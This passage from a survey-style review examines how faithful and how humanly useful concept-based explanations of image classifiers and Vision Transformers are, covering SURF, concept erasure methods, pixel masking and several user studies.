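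A test of faithfulness should give worse results as an explanation becomes more random. Kumar and Ahuja checked this on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of about 100 kinds of object. They started with a perfect explanation, made of the classifier's own weights, then replaced its importances with random numbers, and finally its directions too. The table gives the percentage of images for which the surrogate and the model had the same top class, and SURF's error in the probabilities.

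| Explanation | ICE's test (%) | ConceptSHAP's test (%) | SURF (%) | SURF, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 100 | 9.0 | 100 | 0.000 |
| random importances | 100 | 9.0 | 97.5 | 0.862 |
| random importances and directions | 3.3 | 97.6 | 1.3 | 0.883 |

ICE's test gives a perfect result even when the importances are random, because it doesn't use them. ConceptSHAP's test is far worse, since it gives a completely random explanation a much better score than the perfect one. SURF ranks the explanations correctly, though its formula guarantees a perfect result for the perfect explanation.

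The middle row shows that agreement on the top class is a weak measure. With the right directions but random importances, the top class still agreed for 97.5 per cent of images, even though the probability error was 0.862. The top class probably leads by so much that wrong importances rarely change it.

The probability error also has a weakness, because it is sensitive to the scale of the class scores. Scores of (4, 2, 0) give probabilities of about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02). Halving the scores preserves their order and proportions but changes the probabilities to about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), an error of 0.20. In the randomisation check, the error rose only from 0.862 to 0.883 when the directions also became random, so at errors this high, the measure barely separates an explanation with useful directions from a meaningless one.

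One can also randomise the model instead of the explanation by using an untrained network, which also serves as a control for concept names. The concepts and their importance scores should differ from those for the trained network.

### What SURF found

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same ResNet-50, allowing five concepts per output. HU-MCD, a version of MCD, uses an image segmentation model to find concepts that people recognise more easily.

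| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best, the SAE, has an average probability error of 0.195, about the same as in the three-class example. Its lead also depends on the task. For a smaller convolutional network recognising facial attributes, MCD had the lowest error and predicted 96.6 per cent of the attributes correctly, compared with 81.9 per cent for the SAE.

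They suspect that concepts built for a single class are part of the problem. For instance, SURF uses CRAFT's chain-saw concepts to predict the chain-saw score of a parrot photo, which those concepts may represent badly. A dictionary shared across classes, such as an SAE's, avoids this.

The ranking is still somewhat unfair to CRAFT. Its importance scores are Sobol indices, which have no sign. Fel and colleagues meant them for ranking concepts, but SURF uses them as weights in a sum, so part of CRAFT's error is a mismatch of scale. The result shows that a user can't calculate the class score from the numbers CRAFT displays, but not that CRAFT ranks the concepts wrongly.

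Using more concepts doesn't always make an explanation more faithful. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only with few concepts, although its developers had reported it to be more faithful based on a deletion test. The choice of test can therefore affect which method appears more faithful.

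#### One task on a ViT

The benchmark includes one ViT, which estimates a person's age from a photograph. The SAE's explanation differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. Kumar and Ahuja could not run ICE or CRAFT because a ViT has negative activations. They left out ConceptSHAP because it works only for classification. The two versions of MCD were incompatible with the ViT.

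The benchmark gives no simple baseline, such as always predicting the average age, so it is hard to judge whether an error of 3.67 years is small. An explanation that always predicted zero would be wrong by the average estimated age, so CDISCO's error could mean that its concepts contributed almost nothing to the sum. The task also has only one output, and at five concepts per output, the SAE's dictionary has only five concepts. The result is therefore weak evidence about the SAEs with thousands of concepts that researchers have trained on DINOv2 and CLIP.

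SURF works only at the final layer, where a weighted sum can reproduce the model's calculation. In a ViT whose head reads the CLS token, this avoids the problem of the untouched CLS token but leaves concepts in the patch tokens untested. The final layer may also be a poor place to look for concepts, since Elisha and colleagues got their worst concept vectors from the last layer (layer 12) of a ViT-Base.

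Kumar and colleagues had earlier tried to improve the explanations by recording where in the image each concept affects the model's output. This made every method they tested more faithful. Choosing the concepts to minimise the error reduced it by a further 30 per cent or more compared with the best earlier method. In a ViT, the first improvement would help only if the head uses separate positions, so it wouldn't help a head that uses the CLS token. The second brings the concepts closer to the classifier's weights, which may make them harder to understand.

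### Erasing concept directions

A surrogate can predict a model's output correctly from concepts the model doesn't use, if they are correlated with concepts it does use. Showing that the model depends on a concept requires an intervention. Concept erasure is a more careful form of deletion that tries to remove a concept from an activation while changing the rest as little as possible.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, compare three erasure methods:

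- Ortho, their own method, sets the strength of the erased concept to zero and keeps the strengths of all other listed concepts.
- SpLiCE leaves the erased concept out of its weighted sum and adds up the rest.
- LEACE uses labelled examples to find the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

Ortho calculates the new activation as

$$r = z - C\,G^{+}\left(C^{\top}z - t\right), \qquad G = C^{\top}C$$

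where $z$ is the old activation, the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, and $t$ lists the desired strengths. $G^{+}$ is the inverse of $G$, or the nearest equivalent if $G$ has none. In the example with the beak and the feathers, Ortho changes (2, 1) to (0, 2.5). The strength of "beak" is now zero and that of "feathers" is still 2. But the activation has moved a distance of 2.5, compared with 2 for simply subtracting the beak. Protecting other concepts can therefore make an activation more unusual.

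#### Which concepts are enough, and which are necessary

Erasing one concept at a time misses the effects of combinations, so Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of concept sets. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if leaving out any of its concepts means it no longer meets its definition.

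Suppose a model predicts "deer" if the activation contains antlers, or both forest and fur. The abductive explanations are {antlers} and {forest, fur}. Changing the prediction requires removing at least one concept from each, so the contrastive explanations are {antlers, forest} and {antlers, fur}. A test that erased concepts one at a time would find none of them important, because removing any single one leaves the prediction unchanged.

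With 150 concepts, there are $2^{150}$ possible sets. Canizales and colleagues make the search manageable by assuming that restoring a concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. One run of the classification head is then enough to check a set. The assumption would fail if, for instance, restoring "saddle" changed the prediction from "deer" to "horse". They also limit the search, and in one version they check only sets of at most two concepts.

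The experiments used CLIP and two kinds of convolutional network, on everyday photographs and satellite images. For most groups of images, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. However, this result excludes images whose prediction stayed the same even when every concept on the list was erased, which are the cases the list explains worst.

The explanations depended heavily on the erasure method. For photographs that a ResNet-18 correctly classified as cars, erasing "Civic" (presumably the car model) alone changed the prediction for 88 per cent of the images with LEACE and 47 per cent with SpLiCE. With Ortho, the most common contrastive explanation contained six concepts and applied to only 19 per cent. Erasing "Civic" with LEACE may remove much of what identifies any car, because the concept is closely tied to the class. A claim that a concept is necessary should therefore be reported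 with the erasure method used, and should ideally hold for more than one method.

The conversion to CLIP's space adds another source of error. To erase named concepts from the convolutional networks, Canizales and colleagues used one linear map to convert activations into CLIP embeddings and another to convert them back. In one example with a VGG-19, an older convolutional network, these two conversions alone reduced the strength of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44. Erasing "horns" then reduced it to 0.28, so the conversions had a larger effect than the erasure. The conversions caused a smaller drop in the ResNet-18, from 0.77 to 0.65, and erasure then reduced the strength to 0.42.

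Erasing a concept can change the prediction even if the concept is misnamed. For CLIP, one of the most widely shared explanations for "ship" contained boat, sausage, wreck and sea. The sausage direction may affect the prediction, but probably because it overlaps with something else in photographs of ships.

### When the pixels go but the concept stays

Canizales and colleagues also tried to confirm their contrastive explanations by editing the photographs. If erasing "sea" and "freight" from the activation stops a model from predicting "ship", removing the sea and the cargo from the picture might do the same. They used an image-generation model to replace such regions with white, and in some ship pictures replaced the sea with dirt or grass. They made similar edits to photographs of deer, cars and frogs.

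The models still classified 96 per cent of the edited images correctly. Canizales and colleagues found that the removed concepts still had positive strength in the embeddings of these images. They suggest that vision encoders can infer a concept from its context, so an image of a ship on a white background may still activate the concept "sea" to some degree.

Another possible reason is that the directions for "sea" and "ship" may overlap so much that any ship has a positive "sea" score. This would fit Kazmierczak and colleagues' finding that CLIP's score for a body part hardly depends on whether the part is visible. Comparing the concept's score before and after the edit would help more than checking whether it is positive, because the score can fall a lot and still be positive.

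Either explanation weakens tests that remove concepts from pixels. If the prediction stays the same, the concept may be unimportant, or it may still be present in the activation. Measuring the concept's strength in the edited image's activation can separate these cases. If the strength hasn't fallen much, the test has not removed the concept and can't show whether it matters. Most of the models in this experiment were convolutional, so the 96 per cent is not an estimate for ViTs. But a ViT can exchange information across the whole image from its first layer, so there is no reason to expect it to avoid this problem.

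This also affects comparisons that treat pixel masking as the correct answer. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) blacked out the region showing each concept, measured the change in class probability, and compared the resulting ranking of concepts with TCAV's. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. For a fine-tuned ViT-B/16, it was only 0.213 on celebrity photographs and 0.085 on everyday scenes. The values for a ResNet-18 were similarly low, at 0.319 and 0.030.

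TCAV and masking could disagree even if both worked perfectly, because TCAV measures the response to a tiny increase in a concept, while masking removes everything in a region and adds a black patch. These results therefore don't show which method is wrong. The masking method proposed by Tokas and colleagues also has an advantage in the comparison because it resembles their reference. They acknowledge this problem and address it with an additional experiment.

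As a useful precaution, their method tries seven ways to fill the masked region, such as blurring it or shifting its hue, and keeps the one whose effect on the image's embedding best matches the direction of the concept. The embedding comes from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, rather than from the model under test, so the check doesn't guarantee that the tested model no longer represents the concept. One could run the same check on that model's own activations.

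### Choosing a test for a ViT

No single test covers both the patch tokens and the final prediction without further assumptions, so a convincing case that a concept explanation is faithful needs at least two tests that fail in different ways.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses | Use on a ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion in pixels | the effect of hiding or restoring image regions | concepts the model infers from context, and effects of the filling | possible, if one checks that the concept's strength has changed |
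| Deletion and insertion in activations | whether the top-ranked concepts affect the output most | the sizes of the importances, and damage from overlapping concepts or unusual activations | needs an early edit, or an edit to the CLS token too |
| Swapping tokens between paired images | how deep in the network a region's patches still control its effect | the effects of separate concepts within a region | suitable, but needs matched images |
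| Trained surrogate | how well concept scores predict the output | whether the model uses the concepts, since random ones can also do well | possible, but weak evidence on its own |
| SURF | whether the displayed strengths and importances add up to the output | earlier layers, and whether people understand the concepts | final layer only, with results for one ViT task |
| Randomisation check | whether a result is better than one from a random explanation or model | whether a result better than chance is also correct | suitable as a control for any other test |
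| Concept erasure with abductive and contrastive sets | which combinations are enough for a prediction or necessary for it | combinations outside the concept list, and differences between erasure methods | simplest on the activation that enters the classification head |

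## Whether concept explanations help people understand the model

Tests such as SURF compare an explanation with the model. An explanation can pass them without helping anyone understand the model, so only experiments with people can show whether concepts help.

Researchers have used "understanding" to mean at least three abilities: recognising a concept and naming it as others would, predicting the model's output for a new image, and seeing where the model goes wrong, which is often why people want an explanation. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, they may agree that a concept means "snow" without realising that the classifier labels any dog on snow a wolf.

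### Where heatmaps helped people predict the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and had them learn to predict a classifier's output. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted the output for seven new images. Some participants also saw a heatmap with each of the five images. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test, because they could give away the label and let people answer correctly without understanding the model.

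There were three tasks, each with two classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** An InceptionV1 network had learned to go by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. It was wrong on half of the images shown, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- **Leaves.** Shape doesn't separate the two plant families, so participants had to find subtler features such as the veins.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confuses the two. It was again wrong on half of the images.

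Each participant was in only one group of about 30 people. One group saw no explanation. Another saw a map that highlights whatever stands out in a photograph, regardless of the model. This tested whether a coloured overlay alone makes people pay more attention.

On the huskies and wolves, people without an explanation predicted the model's output correctly 62 per cent of the time, while people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps did so 82 per cent of the time. Two of the other five heatmap methods also helped significantly. Three methods raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on the leaves, but none of the six helped on the foxes.

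The methods that did best on pixel deletion, a standard test of faithfulness, were not the ones that helped people most, and the relation was, if anything, slightly negative. With six methods and three tasks, this is weak evidence of a conflict between the two, but it does mean a good deletion score can't replace a user study.

Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they don't show what the model recognised. Heatmaps were less useful when they marked similar-looking regions in the two classes. Knowing that the model relies on the ears helps little if the two foxes differ in the shape of their ears. If they are right, concept explanations should help in cases like this.

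### Concepts on the same three tasks

Fel and colleagues ran the same tasks with CRAFT, which factorizes activations into concepts, and with the older method ACE. One CRAFT group saw only example crops for each concept, while another also saw maps of where each concept occurred in the image. The table gives the percentage of outputs that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

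| Explanation while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| map that ignores the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

In CRAFT's best result, people who had seen fifteen examples could predict a biased classifier's outputs almost perfectly, including its mistakes. But the concepts alone did only about two points better than Grad-CAM, and most of CRAFT's lead came from adding the maps. A bias towards snow or grass is also among the easiest biases to see.

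On the leaves, CRAFT with maps scored one point higher than SmoothGrad. If the groups were as small as in the first study, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The heatmap scores are identical to those in the first study, so Fel and colleagues apparently reused them. If so, they did not randomly assign people to heatmaps or concepts, and some of the differences in scores may come from differences between the participants.

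The fox result is the most important, and the concepts failed there too. People who studied the concepts did worse than people with no explanation, and hardly better than guessing. The drop may be partly chance, but there is no sign that the concepts helped. This weakens the idea that heatmaps failed only because they don't show what the model sees, since CRAFT does show this. In his thesis, Fel considers a second possible reason, that vision models need to reason more like people before anyone can understand them. The concepts may also have been too coarse, because a set of ear crops doesn't show which property of the ears matters, or fifteen examples may have been too few.

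Colin and colleagues describe another experiment with discouraging results, in which people looked for the features that biased a model on synthetic images. Neither concepts nor counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get another label, helped people more than having no explanation. So there is good evidence that concepts can expose one obvious bias, but little evidence that they help people find subtler errors.

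A prediction test on text rather than images looks more favourable, though. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted a classifier's output correctly 98 per cent of the time on one task and 87 per cent on another, compared with 83 and 78 per cent using ConceptSHAP. Participants could see the explanations while they answered, so some may have read the label off them. Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps to prevent this.

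### Recognising a concept

People are fairly good at seeing what the examples of a concept have in common. Fel and colleagues showed 73 volunteers sets of five image crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class. Machine-learning experts picked the odd one out 70 per cent of the time and non-experts 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. After CRAFT split the concepts into sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, but only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant.

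Volunteers also saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent concept, and chose which it fitted better. They chose the sub-concept about three times out of four. This is unsurprising, since a crop usually looks more like the other crops in a narrower group.

Elisha and colleagues used a matching task to compare ConEx with ACE and MCD on a ResNet-50. Each of 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and tried to identify the same concept among five candidates from the same class, each shown as a set of examples. Participants could choose as many as three candidates or none, so the chance of guessing correctly isn't necessarily one in five. They also said which concepts they found recognisable.

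| Method | Correct match (%) | Recognisable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5 | 49.5 |
| MCD | 34.3 | 62.3 |
| ConEx | 72.1 | 70.5 |

The results for MCD show why it's risky to rely on people's own judgement of whether they understand. Participants called more than 60 per cent of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched only about a third correctly. They called fewer of ACE's concepts recognisable but matched more of them correctly, although the difference in recognisability was not significant.

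In a separate survey, people rated ConEx's concept lists 8.5 out of 10 for how well they fitted the class. This is weak evidence of what the classifier learned, because GPT-4o proposed the phrases for each class, so "floppy ears" would fit a golden retriever whatever the network had learned.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used ratings to evaluate FaCT, the network with a sparse autoencoder built in. They showed 38 volunteers the ten images that most activated each concept from a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and asked them to rate how interpretable the concept was from 1 to 5. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the network's individual channels. For 33 of the 38 volunteers, the ranking of late-layer concepts agreed at least moderately with the automatic C²-score, so the score could help filter out poor concepts before people review them.

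For each FaCT concept, one group of volunteers saw images with maps of where the concept was active, and another group saw the same images without the maps. The maps appeared to help most in early layers, where the average rating rose by about half a point. For a concept that responds to upward curves, the rating rose by 2.5 points. This makes sense, because ten photographs that all contain a curve may have nothing else in common.

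The published comparison exaggerates the benefit, however, because it covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. About four people rated each version of a concept. If four people give unusually low ratings by chance, the next four will probably give higher ones, with or without a map. The four concepts Parchami-Araghi and colleagues display are those with the largest increases, so chance probably contributed to those increases too.

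### How many concepts people can use

Concept bottlenecks for birds typically use 112 concepts, and other methods use over a thousand. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how many concepts a person can handle. Their 125 participants saw photographs of scenes with a list of named concepts and their weights for four classes. Participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface added up the weights for each class. In one explanation, "bed" counts 4.2 towards "bedroom" and "sofa" counts −1.3, so ticking only these two gives a bedroom score of 2.9. The class with the highest score counted as the person's prediction of the model's output.

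One group worked without concepts and saw ten example images for each class instead.

| Explanation | Visible concepts recognised (%) | Output predicted (%) | Median time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| example images | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

The researchers chose only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would lead to the model's own prediction, so perfect recognition would have given 100 per cent accuracy. People fell a third short of that only because they made mistakes in spotting concepts. Longer lists took more time and did not improve accuracy. The advantage over plain example images was less than five percentage points and may be due to chance, because accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of more than 20 points.

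Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing no more than 32 concepts, based on participants' stated preferences. Participants chose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts after being told what share of the model's predictions each option would explain correctly. Of these participants, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent chose 64. Nobody had to work with more than 32, so the study didn't find the point at which a list becomes too long to use. Participants' recognition of concepts had already dropped by more than ten points between 8 and 16, so eight is probably a better guide for users who have to check every concept against the picture. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a bug might accept a longer list.

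The limit applies to what people see, so a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts can still produce a short explanation. But showing only the eight largest terms of a long sum can leave out much of the score, so a display should show how much it has omitted.

### The concept images change the explanation

A user may understand an explanation and still learn something false about the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a ResNet-18 scene classifier by fitting a weighted sum of concepts to its predictions. They did this once with each of two labelled image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a cornfield, "dog" was important with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

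Other methods had the same problem. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset. It named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For 32 concepts found in both datasets, the concept activation vectors from ADE20k and Pascal had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although most of them could recognise their concept well. One likely reason is that the datasets show different things. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

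Based on this experiment, concept images should resemble the model's training images. Schmalwasser and colleagues have since shown how badly a bottleneck can perform when they don't. Users can apply their estimate of the difference between two image sets to check for a mismatch before trusting a concept. ConEx avoids part of the problem by cutting its examples out of images from the classifier's dataset.

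#### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet" suggests that the model detects the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this and trained linear classifiers on a ResNet-18's features to detect each concept. They measured average precision, adjusted to make common and rare categories comparable. The median was 37.5 per cent for the scene classes and 7.6 per cent for the concepts used to explain them. For birds, the medians were 65.9 and 2.3 per cent.

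"Bathroom" scored 43.3, while its five most important concepts all scored lower, from 39.9 for "toilet" to 9.6 for "screen door". A model can hardly infer a bathroom from a screen door that it can't reliably detect. More likely, the concept score is high because the image looks like a bathroom. Kazmierczak and colleagues later found much the same in CLIP's scores for the body parts of birds.

A network may represent a concept even when a linear classifier detects it poorly. For example, the network may represent a toilet clearly at one location or layer but lose that detail in the features the classifier receives. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore treat learnability as a minimum requirement, not proof that an explanation is right.

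### Prototypes and misplaced trust

The design of that user study came from HIVE, an earlier set of experiments by Kim, Meister and others (2022) with nearly 1,000 participants. The experiments tested two heatmap-like methods and two prototype classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, all on convolutional networks. For the prototype classifiers, participants rated how similar the matched patches looked and judged whether the prediction was correct. Their ratings often differed from the models' similarity scores, which fits what Nauta's and Hoffmann's teams had found by altering images.

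Explanations also made people more inclined to trust predictions, including wrong ones. In a second task, participants saw four predictions side by side, each with its explanation, and had trouble picking the correct one. Prototypes may be particularly persuasive because the classifier always shows its closest matches. Even when it mislabels a bird, it shows a training patch that somewhat resembles the bird, and few people know how close a match has to be to count as good evidence.

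Colin and colleagues object that this kind of comparison simplifies some explanations to make the task manageable, even though complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. If they are right, the most complicated methods would do even worse in practice. Their own design has the advantage of scoring participants only on whether they correctly predict the model's behavior, so liking an explanation doesn't raise their score.

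### Names, locations and Vision Transformers

CRAFT's experiment is the best direct comparison of concepts, locations and both together. On the huskies and wolves, heatmaps and concepts alone were about equally useful, and concepts with maps were clearly better. On the leaves, the combination added almost nothing, and on the foxes, none of the explanations helped. FaCT's ratings suggest that maps help most with simple patterns that are hard to spot in a whole photograph.

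Neither study paired maps with written names. Participants in both had to work out each concept from example images. Ramaswamy and colleagues used names without maps, and their participants overlooked between 28 and 43 per cent of the visible concepts. Highlighting the right regions would probably have prevented some of these misses. It might also have led people to see concepts that weren't there, because a label such as "hooked beak" on a highlighted region is hard to disbelieve.

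These image studies explained convolutional networks. CRAFT needs non-negative activations, so the leaf classifier was very probably convolutional too. The findings about people should carry over to ViTs, because they concern how people respond to long lists and to plausible but wrong explanations. The warning about concept images should also carry over, since it concerns how researchers obtain the concepts. The accuracy figures can't be applied to ViTs, because they depend on how good the concepts and maps were.

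The benefit of adding a map is the least certain to carry over to ViTs, because the map can mark the wrong place, as it does for DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts. A user who sees the grass around a rabbit highlighted will reasonably conclude that the model relies on grass, and will then mispredict how it behaves on a rabbit indoors. It is therefore safer to show a concept's name with strong and weak examples, and to add a map only after confirming that covering the marked region reduces the concept's strength.
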